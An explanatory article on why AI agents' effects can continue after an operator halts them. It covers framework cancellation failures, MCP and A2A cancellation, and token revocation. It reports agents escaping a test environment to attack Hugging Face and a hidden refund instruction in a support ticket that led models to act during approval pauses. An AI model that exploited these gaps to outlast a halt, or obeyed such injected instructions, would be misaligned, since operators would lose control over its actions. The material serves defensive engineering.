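# Revoking and time-limiting an AI agent's permissions after a halt

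## What can still happen after an agent is halted

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out, such as sending an e-mail, changing a database record or publishing a new version of a website. Companies give agents permission to act for minutes or days, and sometimes need to revoke it at once, for instance because the agent has misread its task. Here, a halt means an operator's decision to end an agent's permission to act at a stated moment. By then the agent has usually handed work to other programs, and the decision alone does not stop them.

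*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study, argues that stopping an agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere, because control is divided among many actors. The study raises this as a problem for the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". In one of its examples, from July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, of which he retained 1,213. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, agentic systems mostly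 lacked the technical means for one, whereas for informational and economic harms the gap was mostly legal or institutional. These proportions are rough because they rest on classification by language models, but they suggest that for agents, the technical means to stop a system matter at least as much as the authority to do so.

### How an agent acts

A language model relies on other software to carry out its actions. *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the usual loop. An application sends the model a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The application's code runs the operation and sends back the result, and the loop repeats until the model stops returning tool calls. The code that runs the loop usually comes from a framework, a library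 of ready-made parts for building agents. For a few tools, including web search and code execution, Anthropic's own servers run the loop, and several operations may take place before the application receives anything.

Most important calls also need permission. A grant is a recorded permission to perform certain actions, and a credential is data, such as a token or key, that an agent presents to show that it holds a grant. The framework sends the call with the credential to a service, which checks the credential and carries out the call. The sink is the component that makes the resulting change final, and the effect is the change itself. When an agent sends an e-mail, the sink is the mail server that accepts the message for delivery.

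The commit point is the last moment between request and effect at which a sink can still refuse. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, a study of the stop controls in agent frameworks, places it where the tool can no longer take the action back by itself, as when it hands off an e-mail for delivery or sends the request that captures a payment. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, points out that this moment may come before the service returns an answer or anyone can see the result. An operator may therefore see a task marked "running" when nobody can prevent its effect anymore. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, instead define an effect as committed once it can proceed without another permission check. By their definition, a payment that a bank accepts today and settles tomorrow is one effect, committed today. Without such a rule,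 every settlement or delivery after a halt would look like a new violation.

In-flight work is work that the agent issued before the halt and whose effect has not yet passed its commit point. Nearly everything that follows is about this work.

### Four events that look alike from the operator's chair

Stopping the model from producing text is easy, because the framework just stops requesting more. Actions the agent has already queued can be harder to stop. A post on the software blog tianpan.co gives the example of a user who clicks Stop and sees "stopped" on the screen while a chat message the agent queued earlier is still moving through the tool layer and may be sent before the cancellation takes effect.

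The exit of an agent's process shows only that one program on one machine has ended. Zhu and Wang note that it does not show whether permission has already passed to remote tasks, queues, triggers or other credentials.

After a halt, someone can revoke the agent's grant or credential, which means withdrawing it before it expires. Services that check the token afterwards will refuse it, but a service may have cached an earlier check, or the agent may have used the token to obtain another. A service that has already accepted a request may also never check the token again.

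Finally, it can become impossible for any further effect to occur. Operators generally mean this when they say an agent has stopped, but it neither follows from the other three events nor requires them. If every sink rejects the agent's requests, the model can keep writing and the process can keep running with no outside effect. Conversely, every process can be idle while a timer on some server is still set to fire.

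Software can acknowledge a stop signal, a message asking it to end its work, and still cause an effect later. Zhu and Wang tested this by starting a worker process, waiting for it to confirm that it had an action scheduled, and then sending it a stop signal. The worker acknowledged the signal and afterwards presented the action to the sink, which accepted it in both of the runs where the controller did nothing beyond cancelling. The actions were inert records on one machine, so the test doesn't show how any commercial service behaves.

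Santos-Grueiro found the same gap in software that companies run. He stalled a piece of work just after the system had authorised it, changed the permission or state, waited for the system's own sign that the change had succeeded, and then released the work. In Kafka, which passes streams of records between programs, he deleted a client's permission to write and waited until every server had applied the deletion. The old request still added its record in 10 out of 10 runs. In Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, a request admitted under the old permission still saved its object in 30 out of 30 runs. In NATS, a messaging system, an operator can purge a queue and see that no messages are stored or pending, but work already dispatched from that queue still published its output in 30 out of 30 runs. Santos-Grueiro paused the work on purpose and chose the systems for their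 different mechanisms, so the results show that work can still take effect after such a change in each system, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

### What carries permission past a halt

Zhu and Wang call anything that can preserve, transmit or exercise permission a carrier. The term covers both live programs and inert data, so an operator who looks only for live programs will miss the inert data.

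Most obviously, tool calls that are already running can continue after an agent is halted. Some are designed to do so. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes splitting a long operation into two tools, one that submits the job to a server and returns immediately, and another that checks its progress. This prevents a slow operation from blocking the agent, but it leaves the framework with no call to cancel, because the framework has already recorded the submission as finished. Even when a call is still open, cancelling it may not stop the work. *Airlock* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, allows the receiver of a cancellation to ignore it.

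Sub-agents, to which the halted agent has delegated parts of its task, can keep running after the halt. They run their own loops, often on other machines and with their own credentials, so stopping the parent does not automatically stop them. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software around a model, treats a stop as a race against sub-agents, running tools, retries and open approval requests. Retries are easy to overlook because a failed call waiting for its second attempt does not look like activity.

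Queued messages are requests the agent has stored for another program, called a worker, to process later. The agent plays no part once the queue has accepted a message. The worker generally uses its own credential, so revoking the agent's doesn't stop the worker from processing the message.

Scheduled jobs can run after the session that created them has ended. Anthropic offers scheduled tasks for its coding agent that run on the company's servers, even when the user's computer is off and no session is open. A user can also leave an agent working by accident. If someone detaches from a session while a repeating loop is waiting for its next turn, the loop keeps its schedule, and Anthropic documents stopping it as a separate action.

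With a callback, an outside service contacts a program when something happens, such as a payment clearing or a test finishing. If an agent registered a callback before it was halted, the service can still trigger it afterward. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes a more troublesome case, in which a program starts a task if it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so the halt itself sets off the task. Lu recommends disabling that task before stopping the agent, so the order of the steps in a shutdown can matter as much as completing them all.

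A reservation is a half-finished transaction. Before the halt, an agent may have set aside stock or prepared a payment with a service that will complete the step later under its own rules. In Zhu and Wang's central counterexample, the controller has received a successful cancellation response, revoked the token, and seen the local process exit. It would still be wrong to conclude that the agent can do nothing more, because a queue has already accepted a message that a remote worker can use to turn the reservation into a final effect.

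### A worked case: the release agent

The following example and its numbers are invented. A software company uses a release agent to publish new versions of its product. An operator halts the agent at 14:00:00, when the following work is outstanding.

| Outstanding at 14:00:00 | Permission behind it | What follows if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten sub-agents, each making one call a second | Tokens valid until 14:45 | 27,000 further calls |
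| One deployment request, already received by the deployment service | Release agent's token, checked on receipt | Commits at 14:00:05 |
| Thirty queued messages to customers | The queue worker's own credential | One message every ten seconds, the last at 14:05:00 |
| One job scheduled for 15:00 | The job's own credential | Runs at 15:00 |

One of the ten sub-agents also works for another team, which approved that work separately. The table does not include the calls it makes for that team, and the halt is not meant to affect them.

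If each call has one effect, 27,032 effects follow the halt. Stopping the release agent's model doesn't reduce that total, and neither does killing its process if the sub-agents run in their own processes. If every service refused the tokens from exactly 14:00:00, which real revocation usually doesn't achieve, the 27,000 calls would fail. The other 32 effects would still happen, because the deployment service has already done its checks and the queue worker and scheduled job never present the agent's token. Revocation would therefore prevent 99.9 percent of the effects, but not the deployment, which is quite possibly the most consequential one.

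Shutting down the shared sub-agent destroys work that another team was entitled to continue, but leaving it running risks letting it finish the release agent's work under that team's approval. Lu observes that incomplete records of who started what make it harder to stop only the affected work, so a shutdown may interrupt unrelated tasks.

### The property an operator wants

The aim is therefore to ensure that, after a known moment, no sink accepts an effect that relies on the halted permission, and that there is a record of everything sinks accepted before then. This is narrower than stopping everything, and is essentially the condition Zhu and Wang call quiescence.

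The known moment can come after the halt, and it can differ between sinks. Suppose the deployment service starts refusing the release agent's work at 14:00:08. A deployment that committed at 14:00:05, after the halt, still meets the condition as long as the record shows it. If the service had started refusing at 14:00:03, the same deployment would be a breach. Khan states a stricter-sounding rule for a single agent run, that no further effect lands once the caller observes that the run has been cancelled or has timed out. The two rules are nearly the same if the halt command reports success only after the last sink has begun to refuse work.

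The condition is not enough on its own because it has no deadline. The company could satisfy it by doing nothing until 15:01, when the tokens have expired and the scheduled job has run, and then producing a complete log of 27,032 effects. So an operator also needs to know how long each sink takes to start refusing, and how much it can accept before then. The mechanisms for ending permission differ mainly in those two quantities and in which carriers they reach.

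The condition also does not guarantee that the whole system is idle, because the other team's sub-agent may keep running. The release may be left half done, and effects that have already committed stay committed. Lu says that a shutdown cannot necessarily undo a change to another organisation's system or recall information that has left. Zhu and Wang treat any repair as separate work that needs its own authorisation. In the example, if the new version went live at 14:00:05, restoring the old one would be another deployment, which the release agent no longer has permission to make.

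## Stop signals and why work continues after them

Most agent software has a stop button or a cancel command, and operators usually try it first. It sends a stop signal but leaves the agent's permissions in place, so it prevents an effect only if every program between the operator and the sink passes the signal on and acts on it in time. Programmers call this cooperative cancellation.

This design lets a program choose a safe point to stop and clean up first. A program that the operating system cuts off at an arbitrary point can leave a file half written or a database locked. But the program's code then determines when the safe point comes, and some programs never check for the signal.

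### From the stop button to the tool

After the framework stops requesting output from the model, it has to interrupt the tools that the model has already called. Whether it can do this depends on how each tool runs.

Python frameworks usually rely on an event loop, a single thread of execution that switches between many tasks. A tool written for this loop, called an asynchronous tool, gives up control whenever it has to wait, such as for a server's reply. To cancel the tool, the loop raises an error at the point where the tool is waiting, and the rest of the tool's code normally doesn't run. If the tool was waiting just before sending an e-mail, the e-mail isn't sent.

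Many tools don't work this way. An ordinary database library, for example, may block its thread until the database responds, which would freeze the event loop and every other task on it. Frameworks avoid this by running the tool in a separate worker thread while the loop waits for the result. Python has no safe way to stop a thread from outside, so cancellation ends only the waiting. The framework reports the run as cancelled, but the thread keeps running and may still send the e-mail.

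JavaScript has a similar problem even without worker threads. It handles asynchronous work through promises, which are objects that stand for future results, and outside code cannot interrupt the work behind a promise. A tool's code can check a separate object, called an AbortSignal, for cancellation, but a tool that never checks it runs to the end. When Khan ran the same asynchronous logic in Python and JavaScript, cancellation prevented the effect in Python, but in JavaScript the effect happened after the framework had acknowledged the cancellation.

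The operator sees the same stop button in all these cases, but whether it works depends on the language and library a programmer chose.

An operator can also kill the whole process, which ends all its threads. This stops everything else running in the process too, and it doesn't cancel requests that have already left the machine. Cancelling an asynchronous tool that is waiting for a reply has the same limitation, because it ends the wait but the server still has the request.

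### Cancelling work on another machine

The framework has to send another message to stop work on a server, and the standards for these messages give little guarantee that the work will stop. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, has separate rules for stopping ordinary requests and long-running tasks.

The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) sets the rules for ordinary requests. To cancel one, the client (the agent's side of the connection) sends a notification with the request's number or, over HTTP, closes the stream where it expected the answer. The server should then stop processing, free its resources and send no response. In a technical standard, "should" means a strong recommendation that an implementer may have reasons not to follow. A server may ignore the notification if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it, or cannot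 cancel it.

The client gets no confirmation either way, and it should ignore any response that arrives later. This keeps the software simple, but the operator can lose evidence, because a late response may be the only message showing that a deployment succeeded. When a request times out, the client should send the same cancellation and stop waiting, so a timeout gives no more assurance than a cancellation.

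For longer work, a server can answer a tool call with a task number that the client uses to check progress. In its July 2026 release, the Model Context Protocol (2026) moved these tasks from its experimental core to an extension. The protocol's *Tasks* requires clients to cancel a task with a dedicated request and forbids using the ordinary cancellation notification. A framework that supports only the ordinary notification therefore has no valid way to request a task's cancellation.

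The server must acknowledge the dedicated cancellation request, but it "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still have the status "working" afterwards, and it may later become "completed" instead of "cancelled". The client is allowed to delete its record of the task and stop checking as soon as it sends the request, so an operator who wants to know what happened needs the client to keep the record and continue checking. Even a final status of "cancelled" means only that the task was cancelled before it was complete, and it may already have had effects by then.

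Each task can also have a stated lifetime. Once that lifetime has passed, the server may mark the task as failed and delete it, but the extension doesn't require the server to end the underlying work then.

Agents that hand tasks to other agents often use a different standard, Agent2Agent (A2A). Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a server that receives a cancel request tries to cancel the task, but success isn't guaranteed. It returns the task with its updated status, or an error if the task can't be canceled in its current state. The standard also lets agents work together without revealing their plans or tools. This makes it easier for companies to connect their agents, but the caller sees only the status of the task it handed over and may not see sub-agents or queued messages that the remote agent has created.

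Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for Google's version of the A2A cancel call, says that if an agent supports cancellation, programmers should expect no more updates about a task after cancelling it. However, a task that sends no more updates may still have a message in someone's queue.

Zhu and Wang defend cooperative cancellation for remote work because the work may have passed a point of no return by the time the request arrives. They also explain that the effect of a request depends on how far the task has progressed. A server can often discard a task that a client has only proposed. Once the server has accepted the task, it may have stored the task in a durable queue. A task that is already executing may have passed credentials to other programs, and if it is about to finish, the cancellation may arrive too late to prevent the final effect.

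### Tests of six frameworks

Khan measured the stop controls in agent frameworks against a standard of four conditions. A "gated" effect is one the application has placed under these controls, and a "run" is one execution of an agent's workflow.

- **B1, approval:** no gated effect of the run happens between the pause for approval and the person's decision.
- **B2, rejection:** an effect that the person rejects never happens.
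- **B3, resumption:** each intended effect happens at most once, even if the framework repeats part of the run.
- **B4, cancellation and timeout:** once the caller, meaning whoever started the run, observes that it has stopped, no further effect of the run happens.

Only B4 is about ending a run. The other three are about approval pauses, in which a person decides whether to approve one action and the run may then continue.

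No framework formally promises all four. Khan infers them from the controls' names, documentation, and an issue in which a maintainer of one framework recorded a missing pause barrier as a defect. LangGraph's documentation, for instance, describes pausing the whole graph of steps rather than one branch. A developer could reasonably reply that the software was never meant to give such a guarantee. Khan accepts that point and calls the failures a mismatch with what operators expect. He leaves open whether each one is a bug, which makes little difference to an operator in the middle of an incident.

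One weakness of B4 as a standard for halts is that it applies only once the caller observes the stop. A framework that takes a minute to report a cancellation can allow effects throughout that minute and still pass.

Khan tested the conditions with small programs that involve no language model, so the results don't depend on which models were current at the time, although they do depend on the framework versions. Each program contains one control and at least one effect. Each effect is a log entry written at the commit point, so the log shows whether it came before or after the pause, cancellation or timeout. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure, and each verdict was the same in at least three independent computing environments. The tests show that a failure can happen, but they don't measure how often.

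The table shows whether the effect happened despite the control. A dash means the test did not apply or Khan did not run it.

| Framework | During an approval pause | After cancellation, tool on a worker thread | After cancellation, asynchronous tool | After a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | Yes | – | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
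| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | – | Yes | – | No, but the report came late |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |

All six frameworks let an effect through after cancellation in at least one configuration. Khan gives more prominence to the approval results, but for someone who wants to halt an agent this is the more important finding. (A further test, of B3, found that both versions of LangGraph can repeat an effect when a run resumes.)

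Khan uses the term "cancellation orphan" for an effect that occurs after a cancellation. In LlamaIndex Workflows, this happens when a workflow step starts a blocking tool on a worker thread and the caller then cancels the run with the framework's own command. The command raises an error inside the workflow, the workflow ends, and the caller sees a cancelled run. The error never reaches the worker thread, so the tool finishes and its effect is recorded in the log.

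A timeout zombie is an effect that occurs after a timeout has been reported. The tested version of LangGraph has no time limit for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program. The tool starts, the deadline passes, and the caller receives a timeout error while the tool is still working. The effect then appears in the log. If the caller assumes nothing happened and retries, the effect may happen twice.

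Some frameworks handle timeouts better than others. OpenAI's SDK does not allow a time limit on a tool that it cannot interrupt, so the programmer learns of the problem while building the application. CrewAI technically passes the timeout test because it reports the timeout only after the late work has finished, but the caller waits past the deadline and the work still takes effect. These differences suggest that developers could avoid at least some of these failures.

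Khan ranks orphans and zombies as less severe than leaks during approval because each involves only one effect in flight. That seems too optimistic for a halt. A single tool call can e-mail every customer on a list, and its thread could work through the rest of the list after the cancellation. An agent with many sub-agents can also have many such calls in flight at once.

### Effects during an approval pause

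An approval pause differs from a halt because the agent keeps its permission to do everything else. But a person who rejects an action expects it not to happen, and Khan found that the rejection can come too late to prevent it.

The cause is what Khan calls a sibling leak. In one demonstration, a LangGraph workflow split into two branches at the start. One branch asked for approval and waited, while the other sent a real HTTP request to a server on the same machine. The request arrived 512 milliseconds before the operator's rejection, but the harness had scripted that delay, and a human would probably have taken longer. In a separate test, Khan varied the pause from zero to two seconds. The effect happened during the pause in all 20 runs at each length, so reacting faster doesn't help.

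LangGraph runs all the steps that are ready together in a round, and starts the next round when they have finished. A request for approval suspends its own branch and prevents the next round from starting, but the other steps in the current round continue. To test this explanation, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows of three to eight steps, each with one approval request and one to three effects. All 577 effects scheduled in the same round as the approval request happened during the pause. None of the 331 effects on parallel branches in later rounds did, nor did any of the 363 effects that came after the approval on its own path. Engineers can therefore tell from the structure of a LangGraph workflow which effects a pause will hold back.

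Khan also argues that some version of this problem is unavoidable when branches run in parallel and a request for approval suspends only its own branch. The framework can make the other branches wait, but that gives up the benefit of running them in parallel. It can instead require a component outside the branches' schedule to clear every effect, as Khan does with an external gate. If it does neither, effects from the other branches will go through while the request is still pending.

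#### How often models trigger the leak

The leak can occur only if a model requests several actions in the same turn. Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two harmless look-up tools, and counted how often models called the consequential tool together with a look-up. Among the runs that Khan could classify and in which the model called the consequential tool, GPT-4o combined it with a look-up in 14 percent, Llama 3.3 70B in 8 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2 percent and DeepSeek V4-flash in none.

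Khan then connected live models to LangGraph on three of the tasks that tended to trigger the leak, with 300 runs per model. The effect happened during the pause in 133 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's chat model, for a total of 215 leaks in 1,200 runs. The effect leaked every time a model made the calls together. GPT-4o's results were similar in two other frameworks, with 121 leaks in 300 runs on LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 in 300 on LangGraph.js.

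The overall rate of 18 percent shouldn't be read as an estimate for deployed agents. GPT-4o, which accounts for most of the leaks, dates from 2024, and Khan wrote the tasks and selected three that were likely to cause the problem. Newer models might make more or fewer parallel calls.

Workflow design also matters. In these runs the models combined a consequential call with harmless look-ups, but Khan's workflow put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on the other. If an application attached the approval directly to the consequential call, that call would presumably wait and only the look-ups would go ahead. A turn with two consequential actions is more worrying, because pausing one doesn't stop the other.

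How often that case arises appears to depend heavily on the task. Khan gave GPT-4o five operations that each involve two independent consequential steps, such as deploying software and notifying people about it. The model requested both steps at once in all 500 runs. But on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks that other researchers wrote, GPT-4o and a Claude model mostly looked things up in parallel and made changes one at a time over 431 turns with tool calls. None of the 71 batches that contained a gated call also contained a harmless look-up. Of GPT-4o's 52 gated batches, 9 contained two or more changes, while none of Claude's did.

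So the leak may be rare in much everyday work, but only because of how models happen to behave. Opportunities for it are fairly common. In τ-bench, the reference solutions for 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks include at least two consequential changes, and the frameworks don't prevent a model from requesting them together.

An attacker can also provoke the combination of calls that lets an action go through during a pause. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket and gave the ticket to four models, 100 times each. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside look-ups in 95 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. The refund went through during the pause in all 121 of those runs.

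### Would a more durable system help?

Developers who run into these problems may consider moving to a durable-execution engine, which records each completed step so that a program can continue after a crash. Khan ran the same kinds of tests on Temporal, a well-known example. Temporal didn't repeat a completed effect when a run resumed, but it also didn't hold back a parallel effect while another branch waited for approval. Khan doesn't count the second result as a failure to work as documented, because Temporal's documentation never suggests that it would hold back such effects.

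Temporal can deliver a cancellation to a running task only when the task sends a periodic progress report. Khan ran the same blocking task with and without these reports. The task produced its effect after the caller had observed the cancellation when it sent no reports, but when it sent them, it received the cancellation and produced no effect.

Programmers can make a blocking tool respond to a stop signal by adding points where it checks for one. A tool that checks every ten seconds can continue for up to ten seconds after the signal arrives, and anything it does in that time still takes effect. Someone also has to add the checks to every tool, including those from outside suppliers.

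Timeouts also failed to stop work on Temporal. A task that ran past its deadline produced its effect after the caller had received the timeout error, and Temporal's log recorded the completion of a task that had already timed out. Temporal documents both its cooperative cancellation and its timeout behaviour, so a careful reader could have predicted these results.

### Public reports of failures

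Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 incidents that directly show one of the failures, all from LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six involve work being repeated after a resume, five involve several approval requests open at once, and two involve cancellation.

In one of the two cancellation reports, part of a LangGraph workflow didn't stop when it received the cancellation error. In the other, a LlamaIndex handler ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or had timed out. Khan's own test of LlamaIndex had the same result for cancellation. Other users asked how to stop a running agent at all, or reported that a cancellation never reached the deepest active agent. That last problem matters especially for agents that delegate, since the work an operator most wants to stop may be several levels down.

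The evidence for sibling leaks is thinner. All five reports about parallel approvals describe problems with how the framework matches answers to requests, and none describes an action that went ahead while somebody was still deciding. Khan suggests that operators may not notice such an effect or may blame the tool, which is plausible but untested. Thirteen reports cannot show how common these failures are, because nobody knows how many runs there were or how many failures went unreported.

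### Stopping somebody else's agent

So far, the person sending the stop signal has had some control over the agent, but the target of an attack usually has none. While Hugging Face didn't know that the agents attacking it were OpenAI's, for example, it had nobody to ask to stop them.

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) tests whether a website can stop an unknown agent by placing a message in a page the agent reads. The benchmark, KILLBENCH, contains 550 prompts for harmful tasks, such as collecting personal data or scanning a site for weaknesses, and 250 harmless tasks for comparison. The researchers tried four kinds of message on agents built from five models, including one whose developers had removed its safety training. They placed the message in the second page of every run and recorded whether the agent stopped immediately, stopped partway or continued to the end.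 Their main measure excludes runs where the agent refused the task before seeing the message.

No message worked reliably. Whether an agent stopped depended partly on chance and strongly on the underlying model. All of the messages also stopped harmless agents, so a website that used one could disrupt legitimate visitors' agents. Results outside the laboratory would probably be worse, because Lee and colleagues made sure that the agent saw the message. A real agent might never open the page, or its software might remove the message before the model read it.

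A stop message in a web page is a weaker control than a framework's stop button because it has no effect unless the model complies with it. The button at least makes the framework stop requesting output from the model, whatever the model would have done next.

### The signal in the worked case

Suppose the operator of the release agent presses Stop at 14:00:00, and the signal reaches only the orchestrator, the main process that started the ten sub-agents. The orchestrator stops immediately, but all 27,032 outstanding effects can still happen.

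The sub-agents stop at 14:45 because their tokens expire then. The signal does not limit how many calls they make. If the tokens lasted 24 hours instead of 45 minutes, the sub-agents would make 864,000 calls after the signal instead of 27,000.

If all the sub-agents acted on a forwarded stop signal, they would make no new calls, leaving at most one call in flight per sub-agent, or ten in total. But each sub-agent that missed the signal would make another 2,700 calls before its token expired. For the sub-agent that also works for another team, a request to cancel a named task, as in A2A, can end the release agent's work without ending the other team's task, whereas killing the process would end both.

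The other 32 effects need separate action. Somebody has to delete the queued messages and the scheduled job in the systems that hold them, and the deployment service needs its own cancel request within five seconds. Even a timely request may not stop the deployment, because if the service runs it as an MCP task, it could acknowledge the cancellation at 14:00:02, publish the new version at 14:00:05 and still comply with the standard.

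## Revoking credentials

A stop signal works only if the agent's own software acts on it, but revocation works regardless because the service that receives the agent's next request refuses it. Revocation can therefore stop a sub-agent that never received the signal. How soon the refusals begin depends on how the service checks credentials.

Many online services use OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving software limited access to an account. An issuer, which the standard calls an authorization server, gives the agent an access token, and the agent sends it with each request. The agent may also hold a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. If an operator revokes only the access token, the agent may immediately use the refresh token to get another.

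### Asking the issuer to revoke a token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard request for withdrawing either kind of token. The client, here the agent's software, sends the token to a special address at the issuer and proves its identity. The issuer checks that it gave the token to this client and then invalidates the token. If the issuer has many servers, the change may take some time to reach them all, so some may briefly continue to accept the token.

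It is usually better to revoke the refresh token than the access token. The standard requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. An issuer that supports both should also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant when it revokes a refresh token. If it can't revoke access tokens, the ones already in use keep working until they expire. When someone revokes an access token, the issuer may leave the refresh token active.

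A success code from the issuer doesn't prove that the intended token was revoked. The issuer also returns that code when the token it receives is invalid, since an invalid token needs no revoking. This suits an app cleaning up after a user logs out, but an operator who copies a token from a log and loses the last few characters may get a success code while the real token still works. If the issuer reports that its service is unavailable, the client has to assume the token still exists and try again later, which is safe because revoking a token twice does no harm.

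A more basic problem for halts is that this request has to come from the client that holds the token. Lodderstedt and colleagues had in mind apps that give up their tokens when a user logs out or uninstalls the app. An operator who no longer trusts the agent's software needs another way to revoke the token, usually the issuer's administration page. The standard lets account owners and issuers withdraw permission by other means. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a common request that a security tool could send to an issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens. If the agent works under an employee's account, though, that would log the employee out as well.

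### Tokens that the service looks up

Some access tokens are reference numbers for a record that the issuer keeps. A service that receives a request with such a token has to check the token with the issuer, and *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines how. The service sends the token to the issuer and identifies itself. The issuer checks whether the token has expired or been revoked and whether this service may accept it. It then replies that the token is active, usually with details such as the permitted actions and the expiry time, or that it is inactive, normally without a reason. The service carries out or refuses the request accordingly.

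With this design, only the issuer has to receive the revocation. A service that checks the credential with the issuer on every request will refuse the first request that arrives after the issuer records the revocation. The operator doesn't need a list of the services the agent has been calling, which helps when agents choose their own tools or delegate to sub-agents.

Checking the token this way adds an exchange with the issuer to every request. To reduce these exchanges, the standard lets services cache the answer, which means storing it and reusing it for a while. Richer warns that a revoked token still works at a service relying on a cached answer. If a service stored a positive answer at 13:59:59 and keeps answers for five minutes, it can accept the token until 14:04:59. Services can choose different cache times, so the operator needs to know the longest one. The standard forbids keeping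 an answer past the token's expiry time and suggests that highly sensitive services might not cache at all.

A service also needs a rule for when the issuer doesn't answer. If it refuses all requests, an outage at the issuer stops every agent and person who depends on the service. If it accepts tokens without checking them, a revoked token works for as long as the outage lasts, and anyone who can block the lookups can keep that token working. A service that publishes software should probably refuse requests, while one that only shows public documents might reasonably accept unchecked tokens.

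### Tokens that the service checks by itself

A signed token contains the permission itself (who may do what, and until when) and the issuer's digital signature. A service can verify the signature with a key it already has and read the expiry time without contacting the issuer. These checks are fast and keep working when the issuer is offline.

For the same reason, marking a signed token as revoked in the issuer's records has no effect at the services that accept it. Each service must be notified separately, and any that isn't will accept the token until it expires. When Lodderstedt and colleagues wrote their standard in 2013, there was no standard way to notify services. Issuers can now either publish a list for services to download or send each service a message.

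#### Revocation lists

*Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) describes a list format that has passed technical review and is awaiting publication as an internet standard. Each list is a string of bits, with one or more bits for each token. When the issuer creates a token, it assigns the token a position in a list and writes the position and the list's address into the token. To revoke a token, the issuer changes the token's entry and publishes a new signed copy of the list. Services download the list, check the signature and read the entry for any token they receive.

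At one bit each, the statuses of a million tokens take up 125 kilobytes before compression. A service downloads them all at once, so it contacts the issuer much less often than if it looked up each token individually. The issuer also can't see which tokens the service is checking. Looker and colleagues designed the format partly in response to long-standing problems with revoking website certificates, where older lists grew too large and online lookups disclosed which sites people were visiting.

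A revocation on a list takes effect only after the issuer publishes a new copy and the service downloads it. Suppose the issuer publishes every five minutes and services keep each copy for five minutes. If a credential is revoked just after one copy is published, the revocation won't be listed for almost five minutes. A service that downloaded the old copy just before the new one appeared will use it for almost five minutes more, so the longest delay is about ten minutes.

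If a download fails, the service keeps its old copy, in which the revoked token still looks valid. But the service can detect the failure, and its programmers can make it refuse tokens once its copy reaches a certain age.

#### Pushed events

An issuer can notify services instead of waiting for them to fetch a list. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines messages that one organisation can send to inform another that something about a user, device or session has changed. CAEP covers "robotic users" as well as human ones, and builds on a more general system for exchanging security messages. In an earlier draft of that system, *Shared Signals Framework* (Tulshibagwale, 2023), either the sender pushes each message to the receiver or the receiver regularly asks for new ones.

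The most useful message for a halt is "session revoked". It can apply to one session or to every session that matches properties such as user and device, so one message could end all of an agent's sessions at a service without affecting anyone else's. Another message reports that a credential has changed, but its standard list of credential types includes passwords, certificates and security keys, not OAuth access tokens. A sender and receiver would have to agree to add tokens to the list.

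The issuer has to send the message to every service that accepts the token, and it can reach only services with which it has already set up a connection. The token works at each service until the message arrives there. In the profile's sample messages, the sender issues the notice 168 seconds after the revocation it reports. Those times are examples, not measurements, but the format has separate fields for the time of the revocation and the time of the notice, so its designers evidently expected them to differ.

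A lost message is worse than a failed download because the service may not detect the loss. To the service, a missing message looks the same as a day without revocations. Tulshibagwale (2025) notes in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!* that the framework lets senders and receivers verify their connection. This check is useful, but passing it at 13:55 doesn't prove that a message sent at 14:00 arrived.

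Even a message that arrives may not end the agent's access. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for products that exchange these messages, but it doesn't require every product to support every use. It gives receivers information they can use to restrict access, and each receiver's own software determines what happens next. A company that plans to rely on pushed revocation should therefore find out what each service does with a "session revoked" message, and how quickly. It also needs tokens that expire, in case a message goes missing.

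### An intermediary that the owner can switch off

Computer scientists faced the same problem long before OAuth. In the 1970s, some operating systems controlled access with capabilities, unforgeable references that name an object, such as a region of memory, and permit certain uses of it. A program could freely copy its capabilities and pass them on. Redell (1974) observed in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* that under this arrangement "privileges once granted can never be revoked", because the recipient may have made copies that the original owner can't find.

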